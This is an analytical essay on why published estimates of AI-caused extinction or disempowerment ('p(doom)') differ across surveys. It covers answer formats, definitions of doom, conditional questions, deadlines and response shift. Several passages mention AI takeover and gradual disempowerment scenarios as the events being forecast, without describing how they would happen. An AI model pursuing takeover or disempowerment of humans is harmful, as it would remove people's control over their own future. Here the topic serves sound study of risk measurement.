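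On balance, Grace's reply makes it unlikely that researchers' average concern is just a product of the percentage scale. The 5% median is less reliable, because it depends on what people who gave low percentages meant by them.

### Which format is right?

Neither the graduates' 2% nor their 1 in 30 million can be checked against an outcome, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the second answer because it came later or after more information. The researchers chose the examples, and if they had listed ten events with probabilities between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100, people who wanted to say "lower than all of these" would probably have answered something like 1 in 200. Taken literally, the median answer in odds also implies that AI is a third as likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 as a random newborn is to become US president, which the graduates might not accept.

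The institute's approach is to test the formats on questions with known answers. Researchers can ask one group for the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge as a percentage, ask another for the odds, and see which group gets closer to the true figure. By 2024 a project of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, who were giving more accurate answers for rare events in some formats than in others.

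If such a test uses only events with tiny probabilities, any format that lowers people's estimates will look accurate, even if it would also lower estimates that ought to be high. The test therefore needs events of moderate probability as well, which Atanasov's project includes. Even then, researchers can check estimates of lightning deaths against past records, which they can't do for AI extinction. Karger hopes to extend the test towards AI extinction in stages, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time, when past records are only partly relevant. A format that did well at every stage would be a better choice for p(doom) surveys, although nobody could verify its accuracy on AI extinction itself.

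### Splitting the outcome

People also change their estimates when a question breaks an event into parts. In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the US had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes was 32% as a single category and 53% when split into parts. The estimates for all six parts added up to 126%.

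Their explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, which they call its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a hypothesis into parts usually raises its total support, because the parts remind people of cases that the general label doesn't. Suppose that "AI causes human extinction" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause human extinction" has 19. The judged probability is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the question instead lists an engineered pandemic, loss of control and an automated war, each with a support of 0.6, the total is 1.8. The probability rises to 1.8/20.8, or 8.7%, although the respondent has learned nothing new about AI. Listing several ways for humanity to survive would lower the answer in the same way.

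Support theory may also explain why the control version of the AI Impacts question drew higher answers than the general version. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because the two versions describe different events.

The number of options also affects the probabilities people give. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) report five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* in which people divided probability among a list of outcomes. Their answers leaned towards equal shares, whatever the list contained. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each option the same probability and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but specialists in decision analysis showed it too.

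A simple formula captures this. If b is what a person believes and n is the number of options, the stated probability is

λ/n + (1 − λ)b

where λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. With the five options in AI Impacts' question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the pull is towards 20%. A direct question about extinction has two possible outcomes, so there the pull is towards 50%. One belief can therefore produce a lower number in the five-outcome question than in the direct one, which is what happened in 2023, when the means were 9% and 16.2%. If both questions described the same event, a λ of 0.24 and a belief of 5.5% would reproduce both figures exactly.

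The same λ does not fit the previous wave, however. The 2022 means were 14% and 15.7%, which would need a λ of about 0.06 and a belief of nearly 14%. The two questions kept their formats, so there is no obvious reason for λ to quadruple in a year. A pull toward equal shares may explain much of the gap in 2023, but something else would have to explain why the gap widened.

### Fifty-fifty

Some people answer 50% because they think an event is as likely as not, while others do so because they have no idea how likely it is. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that the second meaning is common because people say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. In later experiments with health questions, respondents were less likely to answer 50% when they marked a point on a line from 0% to 100% than when they wrote a number. The difference was largest among people least comfortable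 with numbers.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed are very comfortable with numbers, but "no idea" is a reasonable answer to the question they faced. A few such answers, given as 50%, can raise the mean considerably. In the invented group of 100 researchers, 13 said 50%. If all 13 meant "don't know" and the analyst left them out, the mean would fall from 16.3% to 11.2%, while the median would stay at 5%. Tiny probabilities reported as larger ones can instead distort the median while barely changing the mean.

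The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people who answer 50% to certain questions whether they think the event is as likely to happen as not, or are just unsure. An AI survey could easily add this follow-up, and could ask people who answer 5% or 10% a similar question.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The answer format also led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport a result from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It presented 23%, a predicted share of votes, as the probability of rapid AI progress. The question, which was three and a half pages long, described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A footnote in the report gave a third interpretation of the figure, as the probability that panellists would choose the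 rapid scenario.

The probability of a scenario, the probability that panellists will choose it and the share of them who will choose it are three different quantities. Let p be a person's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that they expect to recognise it if it happens, and b the share that they expect to vote for it by mistake if it doesn't. The share that they should predict is

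S = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, with a at 85% and b at 20%, should therefore predict 35%. If someone with the same a and b answered 23%, that would imply they think rapid progress is only about 5% likely. The same answer from someone who trusted the panel more, with a at 90% and b at 5%, would imply 21%.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards predicting the average outcome, here 35%. Under absolute error, the best prediction would be 20%, the share this person expects in the more likely case. Critics doubted that many panellists made such calculations midway through a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute had already excluded another question, on students' use of AI, from its analysis because so many people misunderstood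 it.

One critic also objected that panellists were choosing the closest match among three scenarios, and that even the slow one was ambitious, with household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less progress than that could only assign the probability to "slow". The critic worried that the scenarios themselves could anchor panellists' answers.

Karger defended the format on two grounds. First, the forecasts can be scored, because anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030 even if people disagree about which scenario came true. Second, a group of experts is a better judge than one stubborn member who will say "rapid" whatever happens. An earlier experiment by the institute's researchers gives the method some support. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. The group paid for predicting superforecasters' forecasts was about as accurate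 as the group paid for accuracy, and both were more accurate than the group with no such incentive. However, those questions were short-range and had answers that the researchers could check.

This is a good case for asking the question, but the answers still don't record what panellists themselves expect. To learn that, the institute would also have to ask for their own probability, as its critics proposed. The institute corrected the wording of its report. Karger said that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence and that the criticism had no large effect on them. The critic who wrote the fullest account of the error called this a fair point and noted that the question was one of 18. But the correction can't show which question each panellist thought they were answering. If the 23% rises in a later wave, panellists may have come to expect faster progress,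 or they may only expect their colleagues to be more easily impressed.

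## What counts as doom, and does its meaning drift?

Two questions in the same format can still be about different events. Discussions of p(doom) mix the probability that almost everyone dies with the probability that people survive but machines run the world permanently, and the probability that AI does $100 billion of damage. Someone whose views never changed would reasonably give a different answer for each.

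### Six outcomes

These are the main definitions behind the published figures:

- In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.
- In its current expert panel, LEAP, the bar is lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts a global catastrophe if over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.
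- AI Impacts' direct questions are about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- AI Impacts' five-outcome question is about effects that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and respondents decide what else belongs there.
- The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out.
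- Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use the widest definition. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. For its 272 experts, a catastrophe could be more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something intangible on the same scale, such as authoritarian lock-in or a total surveillance state.

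If every event that meets one definition also meets a second, a coherent person must give the second at least as much probability. With the same deadline, causes and assumptions, this produces two chains:

extinction ≤ fewer than 5,000 survivors ≤ more than 1 million deaths

extinction ≤ extinction or similar disempowerment ≤ "extremely bad"

The last step holds only for people who regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, and a few don't.

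Some definitions overlap without either containing the other. A plague that kills a third of humanity is a global catastrophe in LEAP's sense, but if the survivors recover, it is neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment. Permanently losing control to machines without anyone being killed would be disempowerment but not a global catastrophe in LEAP's sense. Someone can therefore consistently assign a higher probability to either outcome. Even extinction can fall outside LEAP's definition if it happens slowly enough, for example through falling births over two centuries.

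A person with fixed views might put 3% on AI causing extinction, 7% on AI permanently disempowering humanity without mass deaths, and 5% on some other extreme harm, meaning a disaster that kills billions but from which the survivors recover. The three outcomes can't happen together, so she can add their probabilities.

| Outcome in the question | Extinction (3%) | Disempowerment (7%) | Mass death, then recovery (5%) | Her answer |
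|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Yes | No | No | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die | Yes | No | Yes | 8% |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Yes | Only if it ruins humanity's potential | No | 3% to 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Yes | Yes | No | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Delphi catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15% or more |

Her answers of 3%, 10% and 15% all describe the same beliefs. The gap between 3% and 15% is 1.74 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between the medians for AI Impacts' different wordings.

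Forecasters' estimates also vary with the definition of doom. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave AI a 12% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance of causing human extinction by then. The median superforecaster's estimates were about 2% and 0.38%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to literal human extinction in about a quarter of cases. Another researcher, who mostly agrees with him, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at 35%. Together, these imply about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction. A newspaper could report either 35% or 9% as that researcher's p(doom).

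### The $100 billion threshold

The Delphi experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about between 2025 and 2030. Their average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments took no new measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

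The researchers set the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion in a pilot, then raised it to $100 billion before the survey began because some risks were already doing more than $10 billion of damage a year. With the old limit, some experts would have been estimating the chance of something that had already happened. The change also left a gap in the scale, since the next level down stops at $10 billion and a $50 billion loss fits no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match, and that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

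LEAP also uses a $100 billion threshold, but for a "major harm event", a category that 50 deaths would also meet. In mid-2026 the median expert on the panel put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%. For the death of more than 10% of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The same panel answered both questions in the same survey, and its median estimates differ at least twelvefold.

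Figures with such different thresholds still appear together. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, then presents the Delphi result, also given as 10%, as less alarming. The comparison is fair because the article states both outcomes, but the article also merges the 18 risks into one. The experts gave each risk separately a chance of at least 10%, and the researchers did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. That chance can't be lower than the 21.5% for the most likely risk, and it could be much higher.

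Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They attribute the difference partly to the tournaments' definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths. They also accept that experts on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The definition probably explains a large part of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking the same people both questions.

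### Given what, and caused by what?

A question can also be conditional on advanced AI arriving, as AI Impacts' five-outcome question is. The woman in the example gives 15% to all extreme harms. If she thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 75% chance of ever arriving, and that none of these harms can happen without it, her answer to the five-outcome question should be 15/75, or 20%.

LEAP asked for two conditional estimates, one for slow and one for rapid AI progress up to 2030. By 2100, the median expert's chance of an AI-related global catastrophe was 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. An unconditional estimate is an average of such figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

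P(doom) = P(slow) × P(doom given slow) + P(rapid) × P(doom given rapid)

This example leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario for simplicity. Someone who accepts both medians and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely should answer 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If a run of impressive new models persuades them that rapid progress is 50% likely, their answer should rise to 6%. They now expect faster progress but think each kind of progress is as dangerous as before, and their answers to an unconditional question don't show which of these views changed.

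Questions also differ in which causes count. AI Impacts' control version covers only catastrophes that happen because humans can't control AI. Other wordings are narrower still. AI Impacts lists a survey that asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. One question asked about this happening because of too little technical safety research, and another about it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The second question excludes a catastrophe caused by a terrorist who uses AI to design a deadly virus, because the AI did what he intended.

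Whether doom includes misuse matters a great deal, because more researchers worry about misuse than about badly set goals. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio, between 69% and 72% were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These are ratings of concern over the next thirty years, not probabilities of doom. A scenario can worry more people because it is more likely, even if it would do less damage. Still, a respondent who leaves misuse out of "future AI advances causing human extinction" is answering a narrower question than one who includes it.

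As AI spreads, it becomes harder to say which disasters it caused. When LEAP asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as AI-related ones, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and saw the non-AI risks as substantial on their own. If the first group is right, p(doom) could rise over the years without the world becoming more dangerous, because wars and pandemics would increasingly count as AI catastrophes.

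Finally, respondents have to guess what the world will do about the risk, unless the question tells them. The Delphi experts gave one estimate for a world without new measures and another for a world with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a drop of 0.70 in log-odds, which is slightly less than a drop from 10% to 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario vague to avoid anchoring people on a budget figure, and they note that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

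Most p(doom) questions don't mention policy, so the answers include a forecast of how governments and companies will react. A researcher who becomes more afraid of the technology may also come to expect tougher regulation, and the two changes can cancel out in her estimate. Marcus Williams's 70% estimate, by contrast, assumes no such reaction.

### The safety leaders' 25%

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees in a survey, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers included in the published results. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

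It is tempting to put the 25% next to the AI Impacts median of 10% from 2024 and conclude that safety leaders are two and a half times as worried as AI researchers in general. The questions are similar, but they differ in at least three ways:

- The summit question mentions no cause, so it includes nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that could end humanity. This raises the answer.
- It has a deadline of 2100, whereas AI Impacts' general version has none. This lowers the answer.
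- AI Impacts asks about disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe", which ties it to extinction. The summit question requires only that the disempowerment be permanent, which is easier to satisfy.

The comparison still suggests that the leaders are more worried, though it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much more. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023, and no plausible difference in wording would produce that by itself. If the summit respondents attributed two-thirds of their risk to AI, as the LEAP experts did when imagining rapid progress, their median would be about 17%, still above 10%. This calculation is rough because the two-thirds comes from other people answering a question about mass deaths.

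People at a summit on human survival are likely to be more worried about AI, because those who think it is harmless rarely attend. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their similar views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Neither point matters much for comparing this group's answers over time, as long as the organisers invite the same kinds of people again.

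The respondents' comments show how differently they read the question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of today's kind remained. A third asked how much control most of us have over our time even now.

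It is also unclear whether humanity counts as disempowered if a few humans use AI to rule the rest permanently. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe, but the tournament's definition excludes it. The summit question doesn't specify, although 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into preventing this outcome.

### How much of the number is extinction?

It isn't clear how much of the probability reported in the AI Impacts survey refers to literal extinction, and the FAQ lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. Katja Grace explains that the team made the question broader than extinction to cover any outcome that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She sees some evidence that extinction's share is low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and, in her experience, AI researchers tend to worry more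 about things other than extinction.

The evidence for a low share is weak, as she presents it, because people who write comments may not be typical. But the question is compatible with any share. If a coherent researcher answers 10%, they think extinction caused by AI is at most 10% likely, but their estimate for extinction alone could be 9% or one in a million.

Grace adds that this may matter more than people expect, because "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. Someone who reads "extinction" and thinks of an engineered virus may never consider a slow transfer of decisions to machines. Two people with the same views could then give different answers depending on which word they focused on.

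Journalists often narrow doom to extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Losing control of AI could lead to extinction, but Christiano's phrase also covers worlds in which people survive, while the headline mentions only extinction.

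### When the meaning changes

A reader can find all the differences described so far by comparing the questions. It is much harder to notice a change in how respondents understand the same question.

Health psychologists call this response shift, and they study it because patients rate their own health over months or years of illness. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) distinguish three forms in *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research*. In recalibration, a person's internal standard changes, so a patient who has since had far worse pain may give a 4 to pain she once rated a 7. In reprioritization, the parts of the concept change in importance, so a patient may come to judge her quality of life more by her family and less by her mobility. In reconceptualization, the concept itself changes, and she may now include things in "health" that she used to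 leave out.

George Howard and colleagues described a classic case in 1979. People who had attended a workshop meant to make them less dogmatic rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards. In interviews, they explained that the workshop had shown them how dogmatic they had been beforehand. Researchers have since often used a "then-test", in which people rate, after the event, how they were before it. If this rating differs from the one they gave before the event, their standard for judging themselves has probably changed.

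In another much-cited study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed people with serious and persistent disabilities. Just over half rated their quality of life as good or excellent, which surprises many people without disabilities. Response shift is one explanation. A simpler one is that many of them had found ways to live well and meant their ratings literally.

The then-test has a similar weakness because it depends on memory, and people may revise what they remember to fit a belief that they have changed. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled the studies in 2006, they found mostly small shifts. Response shift is therefore possible in any repeated survey, but researchers shouldn't assume it is large.

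All three forms could affect p(doom). A respondent who takes up forecasting may start to answer 2% when she feels the same unease she used to express as 10%, which is recalibration. One who comes to see permanent dictatorship as no better than extinction may start to count it as "extremely bad", which is reprioritization.

Reconceptualization seems the most likely of the three, because people's accounts of AI catastrophe have changed. In the older account, a single superhuman system escapes control and seizes power in days or weeks. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed another, which they call gradual disempowerment. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent, and this need limits how much power anyone can hold. If AI gradually removes that need, voting, consumer choice and strikes may lose their force,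 even if nobody seizes power.

Suppose the woman who puts 3% on extinction and 7% on disempowerment splits the 7 points into 2 for a sudden takeover and 5 for a gradual loss of control. If she counts only extinction and sudden takeover when she first answers AI Impacts' question, she says 5%. Two years later, she has read about gradual disempowerment, which she always thought possible but had never counted as doom, and she says 10%. Her answer has doubled, but her expectations about the future haven't changed.

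That happens to match the rise in the AI Impacts median between 2023 and 2024, but is a poor explanation for it. If many researchers had widened their idea of doom this much, the mean should have risen by far more than two points, unless they had also become less worried about other scenarios.

The AI Impacts surveys can't measure response shift in individuals because each wave asks new people, and the summit figures come from a single month. So neither gives direct evidence about whether respondents' idea of doom has moved from sudden takeover to gradual loss of control. LEAP follows the same people over time, so it could add a then-test, asking them what they would now say about the risk as they saw it a year ago and comparing this with what they said then. When AI Impacts develops its questions, it already asks test respondents to think aloud about what the questions mean. Doing this in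 every wave would show whether "disempowerment" still brings the same scenarios to mind.

Surveys taken before and after a talk need such a check most, since they closely resemble Howard's workshop. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered the same question before and after a discussion of AI risk. A discussion like that can change both how likely people think a catastrophe is and what they count as one.

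## How should a deadline change the answer, and does it?

Two people who agree on what counts as doom may still be estimating its probability over different periods. AI Impacts' general question has no deadline, the deadline in its 100-year version moves later with each survey wave, and the deadline at the summit of safety leaders was 2100. A coherent person's estimate for a longer period is at least as high as their estimate for a shorter one, and how much higher it should be depends on when they expect the danger to come.

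### Adding up the years

Statisticians describe a risk that lasts for years by its hazard, which is roughly the chance that the event happens in a particular year if it hasn't happened already. To find the probability that it happens by some date, add up the hazard for every year until then and call the total H. Then

P(by the date) = 1 − exp(−H)

When H is small, P is almost equal to H. As H grows, P falls further below it, because a hazard in year 90 matters only if humanity has survived the first 89 years.

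Take someone who puts the hazard from AI at a constant 0.2% a year. Over 10 years H is 0.02 and the probability is 2.0%. Over 100 years H is 0.2 and the probability is 18.1%, somewhat less than ten times as much. Her answers also depend on when she gives them, in a way that differs between a fixed date, a rolling window and no limit at all:

| Horizon | Asked in 2023 | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
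| By 2100 | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| Within the next 10 years | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Within the next 100 years | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Her answer for 2100 falls by half a point because three dangerous years have passed safely. That change is too small for a survey to detect, but the drop is proportionally larger for nearer deadlines. Her answer for 2030 would fall from 1.4% to 0.8%.

The bottom row shows that a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain in the end, so hardly anyone can believe in one. Someone who answers 10% to a question with no deadline must think that the hazard eventually falls toward zero, so that it adds up to only 0.105 over the whole future. People usually think this because they picture a dangerous transition, in which humanity either loses control of advanced AI fairly soon after building it or learns to live with it.

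If a forecaster expects the risk to come with a transition to advanced AI, even her answer for a rolling window can change while her beliefs stay the same. Someone who is sure that advanced AI will arrive in 2040, and will immediately bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, should answer 0% for the next ten years if asked in 2029 and 20% if asked in 2031. Her answers for 2100 and for all time should be 20% both times.

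### The same danger, sooner

In practice, people change their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose a researcher always thinks advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would come soon after it arrives. Between two survey waves, a run of impressive models persuades him that advanced AI will arrive sooner than he had expected.

| Horizon | Chance that advanced AI arrives | His p(doom) | Change in log-odds |
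|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10%, then 40% | 2%, then 8% | 1.45 |
| By 2100 | 80%, then 95% | 16%, then 19% | 0.21 |
| No limit | 100% both times | 20% both times | 0 |

His ten-year answer quadruples, a change in log-odds nearly twice as large as going from 5% to 10%. His answer for 2100 rises a little, and the one for all time stays the same.

His view of how dangerous the technology is hasn't changed, and only his answer with no deadline shows that. The jump to 8% is still a real change of belief, because he now expects a much riskier decade, and that matters to a government deciding how quickly to pass a law. But it would be wrong to report that he has become four times as worried about what advanced AI would do. His answer for 2100 mixes his views on danger and timing, but changes in his timelines barely affect it as long as he thinks advanced AI will most likely arrive well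 before then.

The example assumes that the arrival date doesn't affect the danger. Many people who worry about AI disagree, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research. If the researcher also raised his 20% to 25% for that reason, his second set of answers would be 10%, 24% and 25%, and the unlimited answer would show that his view of the danger had changed. The example also assumes a quick catastrophe. If he is thinking of a gradual loss of control that takes thirty years, his ten-year answer should be close to zero in both waves.

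The AI Impacts surveys fit the unlimited row of the table. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, while the mean answer to the general extinction question barely changed. Coherent respondents would answer this way if they expected the same danger sooner, but so would respondents who weren't thinking about dates at all.

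### What did a 100-year limit change?

AI Impacts asked its question with and without a 100-year limit, which allows a direct test of the deadline's effect. In 2023 the mean answer was 1.8 percentage points lower with the limit, while the medians were identical. The difference in means is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of nearly four points.

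Taken at face value, the means imply that researchers place 89% of the total risk in the next hundred years. They may believe this, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. We can check the answers against their own forecasts of when AI will match humans. If AI will eventually reach that level, and any catastrophe would happen when it does, the 100-year answer should equal the unlimited answer multiplied by the chance that AI matches humans within a century.

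*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data. The surveyed researchers' combined forecast for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so a little over 80% of the arrival probability falls within a hundred years of the survey. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation, reaches 50% only in 2116.

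| If researchers | The 100-year mean should be about |
|---|---|
| ignored the deadline | 16.2% |
| tied catastrophe to HLMI | 13% |
| tied catastrophe to FAOL | 8.5% |
| **Observed** | **14.4%** |

The observed mean lies between the top two predictions, less than two standard errors from either and about six from the FAOL prediction. The data are therefore consistent both with researchers ignoring the deadline and with researchers taking it into account and expecting HLMI within decades. The two predictions are even harder to separate if some researchers think HLMI may never arrive, because more of the risk they do see then falls within the century.

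The share of researchers who gave high answers is more informative than the median. A researcher at 5% who took off a fifth of the risk would get 4% and might round back to 5%, so the median was unlikely to show the effect. Grace and colleagues report that 47% gave at least 10% without a limit and 41% did so with the 100-year limit. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one as large only a little over 1% of the time. At least some researchers seem to have lowered their answers because of the deadline. This is one favorable result among several possible comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

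A century is too long to test well whether respondents account for the deadline, because it excludes so little of the risk. A ten-year version would be a much better test. On the HLMI forecast, between a fifth and a quarter of the arrival probability fell within ten years of the 2023 survey, so a coherent group would have given a mean of about 3.5%, while a group that ignored deadlines would have given about 16%. With as many respondents as the 100-year version had, that gap would be more than ten standard errors.

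The expert panel LEAP offers some evidence of this kind, because its members forecast the risk of an AI-related global catastrophe by both 2050 and 2100. Their median for 2100 was twice their median for 2050, whether they assumed slow or rapid AI progress. That implies that the annual hazard roughly halves after 2050, from about 0.21% to 0.11% in the rapid case. These experts clearly took the date into account, but people who see two deadlines in one survey have an obvious hint that their answers should differ, and AI Impacts' respondents, who saw only one deadline, did not have that hint.

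### Forecasters who ignore the window

Research on judgement gives good reason to expect that people who see only one deadline will adjust too little for its length. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe tests that the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran with participants in a forecasting tournament. Ordinary forecasters gave Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. Someone who gives 40% for three months, and thinks the regime would face the same risk in the next three, should give 64% (1 − 0.6²) for six.

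The superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. With a constant hazard, a 15% chance over three months becomes 28% over six, so their answers are coherent if they thought the regime would become slightly safer after the first three months. The ordinary forecasters' answers are coherent only if they thought nearly all the danger would be over within three months, which is hard to believe about a civil war.

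People also find it hard to add up small risks. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the chance of dying on a single car trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, and others the chance of dying over 50 years of driving, about 1%. Those told the lifetime figure were more favorable to seat belts. The danger is the same in both cases, since 50 years of driving is about 40,000 trips.

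AI researchers could go wrong in either of these ways. One who vividly imagines a takeover may give the same 10% whatever the deadline, like the forecasters who considered Assad. Another may think of AI risk as a small yearly chance and fail to see how much it adds up to over a century. Grace and colleagues say their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, as far as they know. Their skill with numbers may help, but Mellers's ordinary forecasters had practice with this kind of question and still ignored the time window.

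Converting an answer from one time horizon to another can misrepresent what the respondent would have said. If the hazard is constant, an 18% risk over a century implies about 2% over a decade. But a respondent who would have said 18% for any period would not have said 2% for a decade. The conversion gives the answer a coherent person should give, so it predicts actual answers only as far as people are coherent.

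### 2047 or 2116

Any estimate of risk by a given date includes a guess about when powerful AI will arrive, and that guess depends heavily on the question asked. AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of each arriving. The figures for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

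| Wave | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The order looks backwards. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the forecast date for FAOL is at least half a century later in every wave. The two forecasts also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date came one year closer and the FAOL date moved 28 years further away.

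Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL.
- Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines will replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest cases may push the date back.
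- Respondents may think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks, or take FAOL to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines. The question says to "think feasibility, not adoption", but AI Impacts' question testing suggested that some people might misread it.
- Some may not think of occupations as made up of tasks at all.

Disruption seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would have to be both probable and very long to delay the halfway date by 69 years. The list of occupations is a more likely explanation. Its effect would resemble that in the experiments where people judged a cause of death more likely when they saw its parts listed, except that here respondents are listing obstacles. The occupations they most often named as likely to be among the last automated were in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, which includes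 their own. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of the FAOL group the final question without the list.

The survey contains some evidence that the HLMI date is closer than the FAOL date to what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far AI had come towards human level in their own areas, and projected the answers forward. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This evidence is weak because each projection covers only one area of AI and ignores any acceleration in progress.

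Adamczewski finds that the press has reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, so public discussion mostly uses the earlier one. He prefers to combine the questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining them removes the temptation to pick one, but it averages two answers that contradict each other. FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 are also sharply divided, with many people near 0% and many near 100%, so a combined figure close to 50% describes few of them.

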